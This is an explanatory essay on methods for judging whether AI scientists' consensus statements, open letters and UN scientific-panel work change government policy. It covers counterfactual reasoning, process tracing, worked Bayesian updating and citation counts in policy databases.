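# Measuring the policy influence of AI scientists' consensus statements and UN engagement

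## The statements, the UN bodies and what they asked for

Since 2023, scientists who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) have often jointly addressed governments. They have reviewed the evidence for ministers, agreed on lists of research problems and signed short public letters. In 2025 and 2026 this work reached the United Nations. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue, where the panel presents its findings.

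Officials and journalists noticed these texts, but that does not show that the texts changed policy. Ministers from the United Kingdom and India wrote forewords to a 2026 report on AI safety. The UN sent its panel's first report to all 193 member states, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Such attention is visibility, which is easy to count. Leverage is a difference in what a government does that would not have occurred, or not then or in that form, without the text. It is much harder to show, because a minister can praise a report without changing policy, or act on a danger that officials had already decided to tackle.

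### Three kinds of text

A consensus statement is a text in which many experts state what they agree on. Some are scientific assessments, which are long reviews of the evidence by appointed experts, usually commissioned by a government. Others are research agendas, in which experts list the problems that scientists should work on next. Open letters are short public texts whose signatories ask for a particular action.

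Scientific assessments leave out policy demands on purpose. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, which drew on a workshop of AI and international relations experts, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that an assessment should bear directly on policy without prescribing any, since its authors would otherwise lose scientific credibility and get caught up in global politics. Whether officials used an assessment's findings, for example by adopting a risk category in a national strategy or a definition in a law, is therefore a fairer test than whether a treaty followed. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, set roughly that aim in his foreword, where he hoped the report would help shape national strategies.

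A research agenda succeeds if funders pay for the work on its list and researchers take it up. An open letter is simpler to judge, because it succeeds if someone takes the action its signatories named.

Commentators often blur these categories. Australia's Department of Industry says in *International AI safety report 2026* that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, but IISD, a sustainable development think tank, summarised the same report as recommending that risk managers layer several approaches. The UN panel's mandate is strictly scientific and non-political, according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, and its co-chairs called their report a common baseline of evidence, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Yet The National reported that the panel "urged" governments to cooperate more and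 invest in expertise. The plea in the same article not to wait for common rules was a personal message from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. Anyone who credits the panel with a request of that kind, and then looks for governments that met it, is measuring someone else's influence.

### Making the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the assessment with the closest ties to governments. In November 2023 the UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned a review of the science on the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues record that the UK government set the procedures alone and gave full editorial control to the chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first mandate ran for one year. An interim version came out in May 2024, in time for a summit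 in Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025, just before a summit in Paris. Two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025, and a second full edition in February 2026.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they wrote the second edition. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists comment on early versions. Three groups then read a consolidated draft: an Expert Advisory Panel of government and international nominees, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The list of reviewers includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers adopt the comments they think appropriate. The secretariat has staff from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from Mila, which Bengio founded.

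The advisory panel is the formal but limited link to governments. According to Bengio and colleagues in the abstract of the same edition, it has one representative each from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies. The representatives give only technical feedback and endorse no policy. During the first cycle, the Irish member published a short dissent objecting to the report's "excessively negative" tone, and the report went ahead.

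In climate science, by contrast, government representatives from 195 member states approve the policymakers' summary of each report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. The whole process typically takes five to seven years, and Pouget and colleagues credit it with creating political buy-in that helps findings pass directly into policy. Governments do not approve the AI report in this way, so sending an adviser does not mean a state has agreed to its contents.

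How the report is produced also affects what counts as evidence of its influence. The British government commissioned it and houses much of its secretariat, so a British minister who quotes it is quoting the government's own project. A citation from a country with no part in the work would be stronger evidence. In the first cycle, the writers used only published sources and could not use classified or company-confidential data. Officials with secret briefings may have reached the same conclusions independently. Scope matters too, because the 2026 edition covers only frontier risks, meaning those that come with the most capable systems. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered.

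### From the 2023 letters to the UN

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of scientists signed a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

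The Bletchley summit followed that autumn, but several governments soon put the opportunities of AI ahead of its dangers. The British had called their meeting a safety summit, but France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit a year later. In Paris, the US Vice President, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that same month. Even in his foreword to the 2026 safety report, the British minister Kanishka Narayan looked forward to "security, opportunity and growth". Advocates of tighter rules could no longer count on a summit host to press their case. They may have turned to the UN because every state has a seat there, and to public letters because these could put pressure on governments from outside. This explanation is partly inference, and there is evidence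 against it: drafts of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that UN members negotiated in 2024, already proposed a scientific panel on AI before governments changed their emphasis. Campaigners also kept trying to use the summits. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 campaign for an international ban on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, hoped that states would endorse a first set of prohibitions at the Indian one.

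### Who asked for what

The main texts of the two years, in order of date, are these.

| Date | Text | Authors or signatories | Commissioner or organiser | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first edition | Yoshua Bengio (chair) and about 100 experts | UK government, under the Bletchley mandate | None |
| May 2025 | Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities | Over 100 participants in a conference in Singapore | Singapore's government, as host | No policy demand; a list of research priorities |
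| July 2025 | Shanghai statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety | Chinese and Western scientists, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao | The Dialogues, a series of meetings between scientists | Safety assurances from developers, verifiable red lines, investment in safer design |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Over 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations by mid-2026 | French Center for AI Safety; The Future Society | Governments should "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI", operational and with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026 |
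| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Over 50,000 people by November 2025 | Future of Life Institute | "A prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| October and November 2025 | Updates to the International AI Safety Report | Bengio and the writing team | UK government | None |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second edition | Bengio and over 100 experts | UK government | None |
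| July 2026 | Preliminary report of the UN Panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | UN General Assembly | None within its scientific mandate |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | 1,134 employees of AI companies at launch | Guidelight AI Standards; Encode AI | The US government should "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development |
| September 2026 | *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* | 22 researchers, among them Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark | No commission; a Cambridge AI programme released it | Governments should monitor automated AI research, find ways to constrain it and prepare society |

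The Global Call's request is far easier to check than some of the others, because it names who should act (governments), what they should produce (an international agreement on red lines) and by when. Red lines are outright prohibitions, such as a ban on AI systems that replicate themselves without human authorisation. The organisers gave examples but endorsed none of them, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats, so an agreement with a single narrow prohibition could count as success on a generous reading. They also sketched the steps that should come first. The UN Panel could publish a brief on verifiable red lines, the Global Dialogue in Geneva could gather them in an outcome document, and by the end of 2026 either a General Assembly resolution could invite negotiations or a group of willing states could open them. Observers can check each step separately, which helps because a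 campaign can advance diplomacy and still miss its deadline. The organisers' practical hopes were modest, because even if every step succeeded, 2026 would end with the start of talks and not with the enforceable agreement that the Call demands.

The Statement on Superintelligence, reproduced in the AI Safety Newsletter, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly all mental work until there is broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. It does not name an addressee, set a deadline or explain how to tell whether either condition has been met. Observers can easily see whether a prohibition exists, but they cannot say by when one should have been adopted.

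Pacing the Frontier asks Washington for tools that would let governments and companies slow AI development together if they ever need to. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch on 28 July 2026 (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 a day later (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. Mowshowitz, who endorses the letter, considers its ambiguity deliberate and right because it let people who disagree about the danger all sign. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the drafters had played the danger down. Both are describing the same trade-off, in which looser wording attracts more signatures. A group of economists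 also made this trade-off in a July 2026 statement on AI's effects, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributed their broad agreement to wording that was "tight and vague".

That bargain makes influence harder to measure later. Washington could meet the request in Pacing the Frontier with a working group or a grant programme, or point to something it was doing anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had spent the two months before the letter restricting the release of frontier systems. It had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to release another in restricted tiers. The signatories described their proposal as building on work already under way. If the US takes further steps in the same direction, an obvious alternative explanation is that the administration was already heading there before the letter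 appeared.

The companies' involvement makes the letter's influence even harder to isolate. Notebookcheck named the two non-profits that organised the letter and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic backed it after publication. Mowshowitz reproduced a rough count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that put the signatories at about 4 per cent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Firms of this size have their own channels to the White House, so a change of policy might owe more to a meeting than to the letter.

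GovAI's September paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds, because it summarises a research argument and also makes requests, as a letter would. The argument is that AI systems that do AI research could help to build better successors and so compress years of progress into months. The requests are more precise than those in most letters. The paper asks for auditors inside the leading companies and for those companies to report how much of their research AI systems carry out. Its proposals for slowing an acceleration include a speed limit on the growth of capabilities and the means to shut down high-stakes experiments. It also proposes emergency plans for a loss of control over AI systems. The paper's influence will be easier to test than that of Pacing the Frontier, because one can check whether a later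 law provides for embedded auditors, but it has far fewer names. iNews24 (2026), a Korean news site, counted 22 authors. Several work for AI companies, but they signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology outlet, so their names do not commit their employers. The paper appeared on 28 September 2026, too recently to judge its effect.

The same people appear in several of these texts. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel, signed the Global Call and is an author of the September paper. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs the Panel with him, also signed the Global Call. Pachocki's name is on the Call, Pacing the Frontier and the September paper. Because of this overlap, the texts are not fully independent verdicts. If a government did act, it would be hard to tell which text had influenced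 it, or whether a private conversation with one of the authors had.

The Global Call's signatories include policymakers such as Scott Wiener, a California state senator who writes AI safety bills, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. Both had worked on AI legislation before the Call existed. Their support is evidence that the campaign attracted lawmakers who already agreed with it, and their earlier legislation cannot be among its effects.

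## How to tell influence from coincidence

Laws that come after a statement are harder to judge than those that Wiener and Benifei had already worked on, because the order of events would be the same whether or not the statement influenced the government. To establish leverage, an analyst has to compare what the government did with what it would have done without the statement, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual. Ferraro (2009), in *Counterfactual thinking and impact evaluation in environmental policy*, points out that evaluators can only infer it, through study designs that control for other influences.

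An experiment in Brazil illustrates how much the counterfactual can matter. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021, *How Research Affects Policy*) told some mayors about research on reminder letters, a simple way to get people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. Columbia Business School, where Hjort works, describes the effect as a 33 per cent increase, measured 15 to 24 months after the information session. If both figures describe the same comparison, about 30 in every 100 municipalities would have used the letters without the session, and about 40 did so with it. Anyone who counted every municipality that used the letters after the session would credit the researchers with about 40 in every 100, when the session had persuaded only about ten.

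### Why the order of events proves little

The best-known account of scientific reports leading to policy comes from climate science, and Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist call it far too simple in *Part V* (2022) of De Pryck and Hulme's book on the IPCC. It matches the IPCC's first assessment (1990) with the UN climate convention (1992), the second (1995) with the Kyoto Protocol, the third with a new focus on adaptation, the fourth with the target of limiting warming to 2 °C, and the fifth with the Paris Agreement. Lidskog and Sundqvist cite De Pryck's earlier argument that people have claimed these causal links without showing them, and that the IPCC's image of itself partly rests on them.

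They also report the opposite view, Shardul Agrawala's 1998 argument that neither the convention nor the Kyoto Protocol would have been possible without the IPCC. This is at least the right kind of claim, because it is about what would have happened in the IPCC's absence. His critics reply that too many things besides knowledge shape climate policy for anyone to easily separate cause from effect.

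In one case the political decision clearly came before the scientific report. In 2015 governments wrote the aim of limiting warming to 1.5 °C into the Paris Agreement and asked the IPCC to report on how to reach it, although researchers had studied the question little. The IPCC published its report in 2018. Because governments had adopted the target three years before the report, a historian who found it in a national plan from 2019 might well credit the report by mistake.

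Statements and policies can also share a cause. An alarming new model or a serious accident may prompt scientists to write a letter and ministers to order a bill in the same week. The AI incidents of 2026 are an alternative explanation of this kind for much of what governments did that year. The letter will nearly always appear first, because it takes days to write, while a bill needs drafting, consultation and votes.

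Some policies exist in draft long before the public hears of them. Drafts of the Global Digital Compact proposed a scientific panel on AI in 2024, so no statement from 2025 can have originated the idea. A 2025 statement could still have helped keep the panel in the negotiations or shape its mandate, but that is a smaller claim and needs its own evidence.

Governments may also commission the kind of advice they want. Tony Oweke, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), explains that governments approve the IPCC's summaries and also help to define its questions and review its drafts, as they do for its counterpart on biodiversity. When a ministry's policy later agrees with such a summary, some of the agreement may come from the ministry's own contribution to it. The UN's AI Panel has more distance from governments. Oweke, who represented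 a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the Panel, which the richer countries fervently opposed. A match between the Panel's findings and a national policy should therefore be more informative than a similar match in climate policy. But Oweke also warns that scientists who are completely cut off from governments may produce findings that policymakers cannot use.

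Researchers who study influence often start with a famous law and look back for the science behind it, which they usually find because there is a report on almost everything. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, describe a research programme that tried to avoid this problem. They defined influence, in a sense close to leverage, as governments adopting policies they would not otherwise have adopted. Their contributors then compared assessments that appeared to have considerable influence with others that appeared to have very little. Including the less influential ones matters because there are so many assessments. From the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, experts completed two or three international assessments a year on climate change, ozone depletion and acid rain alone. A study of one celebrated report cannot show why it succeeded,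 because forgotten reports may have had equally eminent authors and equally clear summaries.

### What officials do with research

Influence also takes different forms, and each leaves different evidence. In 1979 Carol Weiss set out seven ways of understanding how policymakers use research. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises her paper. Later researchers have often reduced the list to instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use.

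Most people imagine instrumental use, in which officials with a decision to make read the findings and choose accordingly. Weiss thought this was rare because it requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and clear findings that reach them at the right moment and do not conflict with strong political interests. She wrote that when research did affect decisions directly, they were usually narrow and low-level. The evidence to look for is specific and dated, such as a change to a clause between two drafts, or meeting minutes that record an official giving the finding as a reason.

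In conceptual use, research changes how officials understand a problem without telling them what to do. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career connecting research with policy, thinks this is probably far more common than instrumental use. It shows up in the vocabulary and categories officials use. For example, a ministry that had treated AI as a data protection issue might start to list loss of control among the risks it plans for. The officials who write the plan might cite nobody because they have forgotten where the idea came from, and a search for citations would then miss the influence.

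Officials use research symbolically when they cite it to justify a decision they have already made. The citation then appears late, often in a speech or a preamble, and the operative provisions don't change. Weiss also described a tactical variant, in which agencies point to research to deflect criticism or ally themselves with well-known researchers for the prestige. One sign of tactical use is that a government answers demands for regulation by announcing a scientific study and then does nothing further.

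Symbolic use of research can still affect policy. Weiss observed that research has a better chance of making a difference when it finds partisans who are ready to fight for it. Suppose a minister already favours AI regulation but is losing the argument in cabinet, and wins it by quoting the International AI Safety Report. The government has then done something it would not otherwise have done, even though the report did not change her mind. Daviter (2015), in *The political use of knowledge in the policy process*, criticises scholars for reducing political use to the justification of settled positions, and argues that competing agencies also use knowledge to claim authority over an issue. In AI policy, evidence of that would be a change in which ministry or regulator is in charge.

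### The four-step scale

To keep cases comparable, the evidence in each can be graded on one scale.

| Step | What qualifies | Example | A common rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Noticed | Officials, diplomats or journalists mention a statement, attend its launch or invite its authors | A minister praises an assessment in a speech | The minister's own government commissioned it |
| 2. Used in an official text | A strategy, bill, resolution or piece of guidance cites the statement or takes over its content | A national strategy adopts an assessment's list of risks | Officials added the citation to a finished text |
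| 3. Followed by a changed position | A government announces or votes for something it had previously opposed or ignored | A state that had resisted talks on red lines votes to open them | An election, an incident or pressure from an ally |
| 4. Followed by an enforceable obligation or money | A law with penalties, a binding agreement or new public funds | A statute requires auditors inside AI companies | The provision or budget line was already in preparation |

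In steps 3 and 4, "followed by" refers only to the order of events, so each case needs a separate judgement about the causal link. A change at any step counts as leverage only if there is such a link. A single paragraph in a UN resolution that negotiators demonstrably took from a scientific report is better evidence of influence than a sweeping law with no evidence linking it to one. A case can also skip steps, for example when a scientist persuades a minister in private and the resulting law cites nothing.

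Evidence of step 2 is weaker evidence of step 3 than it looks. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Love of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, which Love explains as a way of building a record that will stand up in court. The proportion may differ for scientific reports, but agencies may also cite a respected report to defend a decision it did not influence.

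Agrawala similarly distinguished between influence on the process of climate politics and influence on its outcomes, and thought the IPCC had both. It influenced the process by creating and maintaining concern, which an organisation can do for decades without affecting outcomes. He also saw indirect evidence of influence in the fossil fuel industry's funding of groups that searched the IPCC's reports for weaknesses. Such spending shows that opponents feared the reports would matter, which is a reason to look harder for effects on policy, but opponents can be wrong.

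### Tracing a single case

Because each law or treaty is a single case, the most useful method is often process tracing, which tests a causal claim against evidence from within the case. World Bank evaluators advise working out what observable trace each action and link in the supposed chain should have left, then looking for it and adjusting one's confidence in the claim. The claim therefore has to be narrow. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, argues that nobody can properly test whether one organisation influenced another's policy, but that one can test whether officials used a particular publication to write a particular document, which then fed into a particular section of the policy.

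Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests of evidence, including the hoop test and the smoking-gun test. A claim must pass a hoop test to survive. If a statement influenced a bill, for example, someone involved in the bill must have known of the statement, directly or through others, before the text was final. Failing this test eliminates the claim, but passing it shows little, because drafters know of many documents. A smoking-gun test can confirm a claim but not eliminate it. A passage copied from the statement would confirm influence, while its absence would only weaken the claim somewhat, since officials can rephrase the ideas they take.

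Most evidence is weaker, a "straw in the wind" such as a meeting between a minister and a signatory. A "doubly decisive" test would confirm one explanation and eliminate the rest, but evaluators rarely have the evidence for one, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods. Collier warns against treating the four categories as rigid.

Befani quantifies these tests using an example in which one organisation's publication may have influenced another's strategy. She estimates how probable each piece of evidence would be if the influence was real and if it was not. The last two columns below are calculated from her estimates, assuming a starting confidence of 0.50.

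| Evidence | Probability if the influence was real | Probability if it was not | Confidence if found | Confidence if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad agreement between the documents | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Large amounts of identical text | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Confidential drafts shared in advance | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

Broad agreement is the easiest of these to find and the weakest evidence of influence. Checking for it is useful mainly because a policy that contradicts the publication almost rules out the kind of influence claimed. Identical text is much stronger evidence, provided that it would be rare without influence. Befani shows that when the chance of such a match without influence is anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15, the resulting confidence in influence is between 0.77 and 0.91.

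Bias also enters through the estimates. Evaluators may investigate their own organisation's contacts with a government more energetically than those of other think tanks, or forget that somebody else published a similar paper. They may also take an official's word as proof when the official is on good terms with the people whose influence they are assessing. These habits make evidence look more conclusive than it is, and they are especially risky with AI statements because so many have similar content and share signatories.

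Rival explanations can sometimes both be true. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends Sherry Zaks's work, which distinguishes rivals that exclude each other from those that can operate together. For example, an incident may have put AI on a government's agenda while a scientific report supplied the definition that went into the law. Strong evidence of the incident's influence would not weaken the claim that the report supplied the definition.

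### A worked example

This example and its numbers are hypothetical. A parliament has passed an AI law with a provision that resembles a proposal in a scientists' statement, and an analyst wants to test whether the statement contributed to the law. Before looking at the details, the analyst gives this a probability of 0.20. A low starting probability is reasonable, given Weiss's view that most studies have no discernible effect on policy. Clark and colleagues report that scholars of international relations are also sceptical that scientific information from abroad sways governments.

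A probability is easiest to update when written as odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

Starting odds: 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25

The analyst then finds an early draft that uses the statement's distinctive wording. She judges this five times as likely if the statement contributed as if it did not.

New odds: 0.25 × 5 = 1.25  
New probability: 1.25 ÷ (1 + 1.25) ≈ 0.56

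Suppose she had instead found proof that the provision was older than the statement. She starts again from 0.20 and judges this evidence ten times as likely if the statement did not contribute as if it did.

New odds: 0.25 ÷ 10 = 0.025  
New probability: 0.025 ÷ (1 + 0.025) ≈ 0.02

The shared wording leaves the claim of influence only slightly more likely than not. It has a weight of five rather than fifty because the drafters and the scientists might both have copied an older document, such as a set of international principles. Proof that the provision predates the statement does not reduce the probability to zero, because the statement might still have helped the provision survive a vote.

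The two findings are not independent, so it would be wrong to apply both adjustments in turn. If the provision came before the statement, the shared wording probably means that the scientists borrowed from the bill, and it is no longer evidence that the statement had influence.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The borrowed wording raises a starting probability of 0.05 to 0.21, and one of 0.50 to 0.83. If the wording were only twice as likely with influence as without it, the original 0.20 would rise to just 0.33. If analysts publish these judgements, critics can at least replace any they dispute. The 0.56 measures confidence that the statement contributed, not its share of the credit.

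### Contribution without leverage

Contribution analysis starts from an account of how an activity was supposed to produce a result. The evaluator gathers evidence for each stage, considers what else could explain the result and judges whether the activity was among its causes. *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* notes that this has much in common with process tracing, since both weigh alternative explanations for the outcome of a single case. Befani and Mayne (2014), in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, combined the two to study a teaching programme meant to improve girls' school performance and found the combination preferable to either alone. They describe the aim as assessing confidence about impact instead of impact itself. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, applied a similar approach to a campaign for universal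 health care in Ghana, which is closer to what the organisers of an open letter do.

Some advocates of these methods reject the counterfactual approach for policy work. Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (2016) draw on research in Uganda to argue, in *Clearing the fog*, that calculating an intervention's net effect cannot capture the many factors behind a policy change. They would instead ask whether a clearly defined process of change took place.

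Nobody can calculate a net effect for a single law, but there is still a difference between contributing to a decision and changing it. If three reports reach a committee and any one of them would have persuaded it, each contributed, but the committee would have acted the same way if any one of them had been missing. Process tracing can establish that officials used a report. To show that the report changed the decision, the analyst also has to ask whether another available source would have done the same job, and with AI statements there often was one. It is easier to assess whether a report affected a decision's timing or form. Even if some decision was bound to come, the report may have brought it forward by a year or given it a definition it would otherwise have lacked.

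### Comparing dates, governments and accounts

A before-and-after event study checks whether a repeated measurement jumps or changes direction when a statement appears. It needs frequent data, such as weekly mentions of AI risk in a parliament, and a release date unrelated to other events that could move the data. AI assessments often fail the second condition. Organisers timed editions of the International AI Safety Report for the Seoul and Paris summits, which would have produced a burst of government announcements in the following weeks anyway. One useful check is to run the same calculation around dates when no statement appeared. If it finds similar jumps, the original jump is weak evidence of influence. Laws are too rare for this method, since a rise from none to one does not show a trend.

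Another approach is to compare governments that had contact with a statement with those that did not. *Domestic dynamics and international influence*, a working paper on climate policy, shows how large a comparison across countries can be. It covers 419 climate laws, policies and strategies in 63 countries and finds that both domestic and international factors drive them. Left-wing and right-wing governments did not differ significantly in how many they passed, but countries with a prominent "flagship" law tended to pass further laws building on it. An analyst of AI policy would therefore have to allow for each country's earlier AI laws, since a country that already had a major one might have kept legislating regardless of what scientists published.

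For AI, the harder problem is finding governments that were not exposed. Every UN member state received the UN Panel's first report. Governments with seats on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report can be compared with those without, but governments that accept a seat probably cared about AI already. Comparing how much each group changed, instead of where it ended up, removes only some of this bias, because interested governments may already have been moving faster on AI policy.

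Interviews can reveal what official documents omit. Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch (2017), in *Global environmental assessments*, drew on the perceptions of people who took part in two large assessments, one of them part of the IPCC's fifth report. They describe how the work created or altered personal contacts through which ideas could then spread. But participants have worked for years on an assessment, which gives them a strong motive to believe it mattered.

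Officials who had no part in the process, or who opposed the policy and lost, are better witnesses. The interviewer should ask them where a clause came from before naming any statement or report, then check the answer against dated documents. If an official remembers a report only after the interviewer mentions it, that memory is very weak evidence of influence.

Randomised experiments would solve most of these problems, and researchers use them to test whether messages about scientific consensus change public opinion. They can recruit thousands of people and show the message to half of them. The experiment in Brazil used the same method on governments, but under unusual conditions. It involved 2,150 municipalities, the policy was simple, and each mayor could adopt it without waiting for the others.

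Few of those conditions hold for sovereign states. The UN has 193 member states, they talk to one another constantly, and open letters and UN reports are public by design, so researchers can't withhold them from a control group. A treaty on red lines would be a single joint decision, with no second group of states to serve as a control. The mayors did update their beliefs when they learned the findings, which suggests that officials respond to evidence about a simple and effective policy. This is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a law that powerful companies oppose.

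### When influence is slow

Defenders of consensus statements can object that all these tests measure effects too soon. Weiss believed that research mainly has its effect through what she called knowledge creep, in which new ideas gradually change how officials frame problems. She suggested that decision makers might take five or ten years, or more, to respond to an accumulation of consistent evidence. Most of the statements considered here are less than two years old, so on her view the lack of visible effects by the end of 2026 would be expected even from statements that will eventually matter.

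Influence can be slow, so finding no trace of it early on is only weak evidence against it. Suppose, for illustration, that a statement with slow influence has a 10 per cent chance of leaving a visible trace in official thinking within a year, and that a similar trace would appear by coincidence 5 per cent of the time. An analyst who starts with a 20 per cent probability that the statement is influential and finds no trace after a year should lower it only to about 19 per cent. If the chance of a trace rose to 70 per cent after ten years of real influence, with coincidence still at 5 per cent, finding none by then should lower her estimate to about 7 per cent. The early lack of a trace is not evidence for influence either, so a defender cannot cite the delay as a sign that the process is working.

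The idea of knowledge creep is also vague about how it works. Daviter notes that Weiss herself regarded the term as largely a descriptive metaphor and acknowledged that researchers knew little about the mechanisms or conditions behind it. A claim of slow influence can therefore fit almost any record unless its supporters say in advance what evidence they expect to find and where. They might predict that national risk registers will adopt a particular category from the International AI Safety Report within five years.

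Several observations would count against a claim that the scientists influenced policy. The category might never appear, even in documents that had to cover the subject. It might appear in government papers older than the report, which would suggest that the scientists were repeating an idea officials already held. It might spread just as quickly among officials who had no contact with the report or its readers, which would point to a common source such as news coverage or the companies' own publications. Or governments might adopt the language and then abandon it. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute weeks after the first full report, but this is only weak evidence of abandonment because an institute's name is a poor guide to what it does.

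Daviter also disputes that conceptual influence has to be slow. He argues that when organisations compete for control of an issue, rival bodies of knowledge can reshape policy quickly, because each organisation promotes the account of the problem that best supports its claim to authority. AI policy is open to such contests, since it might belong to a trade ministry, a security service, a data protection regulator or a new agency. If scientific statements shape how governments understand AI, some of the earliest evidence should be in the submissions these bodies make when a government decides who will be responsible. If the bodies never use the scientists' account of the risks, even when it would help their case, that would be evidence against such influence, available within months.

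## Citations in laws and official documents

When officials name a scientific report in a strategy, a bill analysis or a piece of guidance, they leave a dated record that anyone can check. Citations are therefore the usual evidence for step 2 of the scale, use in an official text. Researchers either count them by the million with software or read them one at a time. Counts can show which kinds of research officials cite, but learning what officials did with a particular report requires reading the passage.

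### How researchers count citations

Many recent counts rely on Overton, an index of policy documents launched in 2019. Overton defines a policy document as anything written mainly for or by policymakers and published by an organisation that focuses on policy, so it includes think tank pamphlets as well as ministry white papers. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined a June 2025 copy of the database, which held 17.5 million documents from 2,534 sources. Governments had published 85.7 per cent of the documents.

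Software then searches each text for strings that look like references and picks out details such as the title and year. It uses these details to look for research in Crossref, a registry of the permanent identifiers (DOIs) that publishers give to scholarly works, and for policy documents in Overton's own collection. Murat and colleagues kept only the identifiers that also appeared in at least one of four academic databases, which left 23.7 million references to research and 7.8 million to other policy documents.

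The analyst next removes duplicates. Governments often publish one text in several languages, so the 17.5 million documents existed as more than 19.6 million PDF files. A less obvious kind of duplication occurs when a bill, two committee analyses and a press release about the same decision all mention the same report.

Analysts also have to exclude a government's citations of work it commissioned. This requires outside knowledge, because the database records who published a document but not who paid for the reports it cites. For example, the OECD's own list of official texts that cite its AI work includes a study of AI and the Korean labour market that the OECD itself published, on commission from the Korean government. The study's reference to "OECD evidence" is therefore unsurprising.

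Even accurate citation counts need careful averaging, because a few documents contain most of the references. More than 90 per cent of documents cite no research, while one cites 14,633 items. The ordinary average is 1.36 references to research per document. Murat and colleagues prefer a geometric mean, which they calculate by adding one to each count, averaging the logarithms and converting back. This gives 0.17, which describes a typical document much better.

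### What the databases miss

The software found references to research in 4.7 per cent of government documents, compared with 20.9 per cent for intergovernmental organisations and 31.0 per cent for think tanks. Law had the lowest share of any topic. Legislators rarely add footnotes to the rules they write, so citation counts are least informative about legally binding texts.

Some of the gap comes from the software, which works best on references in Western styles and struggles with works that have no DOI, as is common in local literature. English-language documents make up 67.1 per cent of the collection but account for 83.3 per cent of the references to research. Using this data to compare how often Chinese and British officials cite an AI assessment would partly measure how well the software finds references in Chinese documents.

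Consensus statements are harder to match to citations than journal articles are. The British government issued the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report as a numbered departmental paper, and its writers also released it as a preprint, a paper posted without formal peer review. One official may therefore cite it as research and another as policy. The interim version had a different title, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, so a search for the current name misses it. Open letters are typically web pages, so an analyst has to search for them by title, organiser and well-known signatories. Officials may also cite a blog post or news story about a piece of research, as Overton acknowledges on its blog, where it calls policy citations "one narrow measure of evidence use".

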